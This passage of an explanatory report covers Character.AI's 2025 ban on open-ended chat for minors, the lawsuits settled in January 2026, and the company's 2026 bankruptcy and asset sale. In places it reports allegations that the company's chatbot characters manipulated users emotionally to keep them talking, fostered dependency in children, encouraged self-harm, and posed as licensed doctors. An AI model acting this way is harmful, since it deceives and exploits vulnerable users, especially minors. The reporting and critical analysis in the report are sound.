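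Her third concern was the "possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access" on children who had become dependent on the characters. Nina's suicide attempt after her mother blocked the app is a reason to take this seriously. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, shared the concern. She asked the state to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

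The company's spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, told KQED that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, cut the daily hours in advance and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. The removal was therefore less sudden than Jain implied, but four weeks is still a short time for a child to give up something they depend on, and the lists help only those who use them. Jain objected to how little the company had said about preparing minors for the change, not to the removal itself. Her organisation had long wanted a higher age limit.

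Finally, Jain said the changes left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependency, for adults as well as children. This was her strongest point, because the ban only changed who could use open-ended chat. Adults, and any minors who got past the age check, still had characters designed to seem human and keep them talking.

### Praise, doubt and self-regulation

Bergman was much more positive about the ban than his co-counsel in Garcia's case. He said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). He called the ban a step, apparently a big one, in the right direction and hoped other companies would follow, but said chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. The ban gave him a good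 part of what he had asked for in *Montoya*.

Garcia, whose view was closer to Jain's, said the company's age verification was "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". A ban that works only for children who give their real age would leave many others exposed to open-ended chat.

Kathleen Farley, vice president of litigation at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, saw the ban as self-regulation, like the age ratings that the film and video-game industries set for themselves. She argued that the First Amendment protects a private company's choice of what to say and to whom, and encourages decisions like this one. A voluntary ban also avoids the constitutional challenge that a law imposing the same limit would probably face.

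Her own remarks show a weakness in her comparison. She expected other companies to adopt age checks in response to government investigations and public outcry over the lawsuits. If so, self-regulation works partly because courts and regulators might otherwise step in. Self-regulation also leaves the company free to reverse its policy. Bloomberg Government noted that critics saw the lack of detail as a reason for legislation, including a Senate bill introduced that week to ban AI companions for minors.

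### Jain's forecast about adults

In an interview for the same article, Jain said the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults are also susceptible to manipulation. By her reasoning, a company that earns money from adults' attention still gains by making its characters hard to leave. Her claim seems right for adults but too sweeping, because the lawsuits had made serving minors costly enough that Character.AI ended their access to its most popular feature.

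Jain called the children's cases "the tip of the iceberg" and predicted that the next wave would focus on adults. A week later, her organisation and Bergman's firm filed the seven suits over ChatGPT on behalf of six adults and one teenager, according to Fortune (2025). Her organisation's role in the suits put Jain in a good position to make this prediction. The suits show that litigation over adults had begun, but because they were against OpenAI, they do not show that Character.AI's adult users had suffered similar harm.

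### Did the ban work?

The best-known test comes from a *60 Minutes* report broadcast on 7 December 2025. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, researchers for the programme logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue their chat. According to the complaint, this happened after the company announced its changes, but it may have been before the ban took effect on 25 November.

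The test shows that the company still let people in based on the birthdate they typed. It is weaker evidence about the age model, which needs some user activity to estimate age and might have caught the same account later. A better test would follow teenagers' real accounts over several weeks and count how many the system identifies.

Kentucky alleges that children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a fake birthdate or using other well-known workarounds. It alleges more broadly, "upon information and belief", that the checks are ineffective. That legal phrase marks a claim that a party believes but cannot yet prove.

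Researchers have added little firm evidence. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes enforcement of the age limits as weak and cites anecdotal reports that minors still get in. Its evidence includes the many young people who share their characters and chats on TikTok. But the study refers to the ban in the future tense, so those observations may predate it. Hwb says there is no age verification, but the same page describes the company as still working on the ban.

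The allegations about Stories are different because they concern minors who have given their real age. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the feature lets under-18s set up scenarios between characters that depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, the company's replacement for chat is exposing children to some of the same material. However, the passages on Stories contain no examples, and the newly unredacted examples that Horwitz reports are about chats. Even a badly filtered story would not have a character telling a lonely child that it loves her, which was central to the families' claims about dependency.

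Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, recounts that a reporter for Android Authority tried to reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's complaint and could not. This is mildly encouraging about the app in October 2026, but one reporter's attempt could easily miss a rare failure, and Oberoi does not say whether the reporter posed as a minor.

No published study seems to have measured what happened to the teenagers who lost access, so Jain's and Halpern's fears remain untested. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* thought restrictions on companion apps were too broad. One wrote that many teenagers use them for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments", and the proposed solution was to restrict sexual content without removing emotional and creative support. This is a reasonable objection to a ban meant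 only to prevent sexual chats, but it is less persuasive against one that also aims to prevent dependency, since the comforting conversations may be what children come to depend on.

Anand told The Verge that when the company tightened its rules earlier in 2025, some minors moved to other platforms "which are not as safe". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, a ban by one company may protect fewer children than you would expect from its user numbers.

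The ban also may not last. On 14 October 2026, after Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they warned that a future buyer could reverse those limits.

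## The settlement of January 2026 and the bankruptcy that followed

On 7 January 2026, a day after the Texas parties announced their settlement, Garcia and the defendants told the Florida court that they had also agreed to settle. Their filing described a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). "Mediated" means a neutral negotiator helped the two sides reach a deal, and "in principle" means they still had to write and sign the final terms.

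The agreement covered five cases in four states: Garcia's in Florida, the Texas case, and the three that families had filed in Colorado and New York in September 2025. Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google were part of the agreement. The parties filed motions to pause the cases, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026).

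The parties did not disclose the terms, including how much the families were to receive, which defendants would pay, and whether the company promised any changes to the app. The filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so the families' accounts of what happened to their children remain allegations.

### Was it finalised?

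The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the January filing but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST. That period ended in early April. In July a company spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had "reached a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits over injuries to minors. The statement suggests that the settlement is final, but it could also refer to the January agreement.

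Jones (2026) provides better evidence in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, an opinion piece published on 24 November. Jones links to a court document and writes that Garcia's case was "settled and dismissed last month". Garcia's settlement was therefore very likely finalised. If the dismissal came in October, the deal took about nine months to complete, presumably with extensions. For the other four cases, the main evidence is the company's own statement in July.

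### What Jain and Bergman have said

Jain does not appear to have commented publicly on the settlement. Lawyers for the families declined to speak to Nolan when the news broke. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed Jain six months later and quoted her at length on Sewell's case, including her distress at finding characters on the app that imitated him after his death, but the article's only comment on the settlement came from the company.

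She also co-authored *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which mentions in half a sentence that Character.AI and Google settled before trial. None of this shows whether she approves of the deal. A confidentiality clause could explain her silence, but it is not publicly known whether the agreement contains one.

Bergman's firm did comment, in a joint statement with Character.AI issued nearly a week after the announcement. The statement credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Bergman had praised the chat ban in similar terms, so he may well have meant it. Still, both sides have to accept the wording of a joint statement after a settlement, so it is a poor guide to what either thinks privately. Duffy names only Bergman's firm and the company as issuing the statement, so it would be wrong to attribute the praise to Jain.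 The statement also said that the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts", which suggests that the deal left them free to campaign on AI safety.

### What Jain's organisation wants courts to order

*Designing Technology Remedies* appeared in May 2026. Four of its eight authors, including Jain, work for Tech Justice Law, and the others are from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the University of Southern California's Neely Center. The group reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including Federal Trade Commission orders and settlements with tobacco and e-cigarette companies. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to make products much safer, especially when a company can easily absorb the cost. They want courts to combine money with injunctive relief, meaning orders that require a company to do something or stop doing it.

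Several of their proposals would change the product. A court could ban design features that contributed to the alleged harm, such as replies that emotionally manipulate users to prolong a conversation. By default, minors would get a version without features that mimic humans, such as the typed "Uhm" and the nervous stuttering in Garcia's complaint. A company that had collected data unlawfully would have to delete that data and could also have to destroy any algorithms built from it. The Federal Trade Commission imposed both requirements on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its facial recognition system.

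Other proposals concern oversight. The company would appoint a senior compliance officer and accept an independent monitor with power to audit it. It would also place documents from the litigation in a public repository and give outside researchers access to relevant data. Chapman and colleagues leave out employee training, which they say has not been shown to improve design. They also leave out remedies that rely mainly on users' consent, because people stop reading consent prompts when they see too many.

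They also partly answer a question that Jain left open when she criticised Character.AI's age checks in October 2025. They favour systems that offer several ways to prove one's age, including more private ones. They want these systems tested for how often they let minors in and how often they wrongly exclude adults, and they want personal data deleted after the check. Because they accept that some minors will always get around the checks, they also want other protections.

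A confidential settlement could include some of this. Character.AI may have promised the families design changes, or even an audit, but outsiders could not check whether it kept such a promise. A public document repository would be hard to reconcile with confidentiality.

The authors do not object to settlements as such, since many of their own examples are settlements. In one, the e-cigarette company JUUL accepted limits on bulk purchases, which had allegedly enabled resale to minors. Such agreements were useful as models because their terms were public and the other party was often a government. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* describes a more recent example, a multistate settlement with Meta that sets binding requirements to protect young users of Facebook and Instagram. Families in five private lawsuits have much less leverage than a coalition of states.

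The argument about money also fits Google better than Character.AI. Google could afford almost any payment to these families, while Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month and might have struggled to pay for years of outside monitoring. The proposals are largely untested on chatbots, because most of the precedents come from other products. Chapman and colleagues admit that it is technically difficult to confirm that a company has destroyed a model.

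### What the families gained and what the public lost

The settlement offered the families compensation and spared them a considerable risk of losing. They would have had to prove that the app caused the harm, and the company was still relying on the First Amendment. A.F. had told senators that the company warned her of years of appeals over arbitration alone. A trial would also have put the children's private messages and mental health before a jury.

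The bankruptcy makes settling look even wiser. If Garcia had won a verdict in late 2026, she would have had to try to collect from an insolvent company, although Google could have paid its share if the jury had found it liable too.

Because the cases settled, the public never saw the evidence that a trial would have produced. In *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, Miller (2026) contrasted the two companies with social media firms that were then weeks from a major trial. Chapman and colleagues reported that a California jury later found Meta and Google substantially responsible for harm from a plaintiff's social media addiction and awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. Internal documents released in the social media litigation showed that far more people use a feature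 when it is on by default. The Character.AI cases left no comparable public record of what the company knew about its design.

Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, clearly values such verdicts. It calls the one against Instagram and YouTube a "seminal moment" on its *Ensuring AI Safety* page. This doesn't show that it regretted settling Garcia's case, since the decision to settle was the client's.

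The settlement also meant that no appeals court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech or whether the app is a product. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's ruling of May 2025, so the lack of an appeals ruling may not have hurt Jain's side. An appeals court might have agreed with FIRE that the output is protected speech, which would have damaged later suits against other companies. Character.AI and Google avoided the risk of an appeals ruling that the output is not protected.

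The settlement therefore seems a reasonable choice for the families, though it did little for others with similar complaints. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harm they attributed to chatbots, including ChatGPT. Any of them who sue will have to build their case without findings from the settled lawsuits.

A private settlement does not bind state attorneys general, who enforce their own laws. Kentucky sued the day after the Florida filing. Several other states had begun investigating because of Garcia's lawsuit, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They tried to negotiate terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*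 (2026). Pennsylvania's medical board also took action in May 2026, alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case number 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the app if it could not find a suitable buyer.

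Its court filings put more weight on costs. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), says that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", left the company unable to generate enough cash. The technology publication 404 Media reported detailed figures from a declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive:

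| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 (average) | about $7 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even after the company halved its computing bill, the bill was larger than its revenue had ever been. Computing costs peaked in 2024, and Garcia did not sue until that October, so the lawsuits cannot have created the basic problem. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that every conversation adds to a companion app's running costs. A large and devoted audience is therefore expensive unless it pays or sees enough advertising.

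The lawsuits probably worsened Character.AI's financial problems. The company said its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, and the pressure that followed the suits led it to remove its main feature for minors. The litigation may also have discouraged investors. Jason Koebler of 404 Media argued that many AI companies have similar costs but survive because they can raise more money or, like Google and Meta, subsidise AI with advertising. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Without knowing the size of the settlement, it is impossible to say how much the families' cases contributed to the collapse.

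### Can the families still collect?

It is not publicly known whether the bankruptcy affects the settlement payments. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated. If Character.AI had already paid, the families will probably keep the money, although a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing. Anything Character.AI still owed would normally become a claim alongside those of its other creditors. Google's bankruptcy risk is negligible, so any share it agreed to pay should be safe. The October dismissal is mild evidence that Garcia has been paid, since plaintiffs don't usually give up a case for good before they are paid.

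Bergman declined to comment on the bankruptcy, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Jain does not appear to have commented either.

People who were harmed but had not sued are in a weaker position. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, these people will generally have to bring claims against what is left of the old company, not the app's new owner. They could still try to sue Google or the founders. States can usually continue enforcement actions during a bankruptcy, but they cannot freely collect money from the company.

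### The sale and the states' objections

Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but it did not bid for the app itself. A year earlier, it had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters without permission. Karandeep Anand, who had announced the chat ban as Character.AI's chief executive, joined Disney as chief technology officer in September 2026. CNN reported that former Character.AI employees hired by Disney would help keep the app running during the bankruptcy.

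The states were most concerned about the app because its new owner would also get its users' chats. In their notice of 14 October, the 40 attorneys general asked that any buyer accept age checks that do not rely only on a stated birthdate, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and wanted limits on using chats to train models without valid consent.

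The company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, according to the notice, and 2.1 million users had given an age under 18. The states argued that the true number of minors was probably higher because the company had not checked ages properly. They also said removing names would not always make chats anonymous, because people reveal so much in them about their work, homes and lives.

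Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions. On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

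By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. In a 20 November filing, the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Jones supports a pause and explains that deleting chats may not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training data and people can sometimes extract it. He adds that nobody has established whether Sewell's chats are still in the company's data or helped to train its models. As far as the public knows, Garcia's settlement did not resolve that. The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy Thomson as the case's consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November.

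Smirks and Pangs won the app at auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The two cash payments would cover about five months of losses at the rate the company reported in August.

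Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep running the app and that chat histories would transfer so users could continue their conversations. The company said the accounts of users under 18, and any data associated with them, would not transfer.

This is a real concession to the states, but like the chat ban, it may miss children the company took for adults. If the company excludes only the accounts it has identified as minors', those children's chats will still go to the buyer. The AI models are also part of the sale, and the company did not say in its announcement that it would remove or retrain any trained on minors' chats. Teenagers who still use Stories would apparently lose their accounts, and the company did not explain how it would prepare them.

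Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to maintaining the app's safety and privacy standards, but a public promise is much weaker than a condition in a court order. Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.
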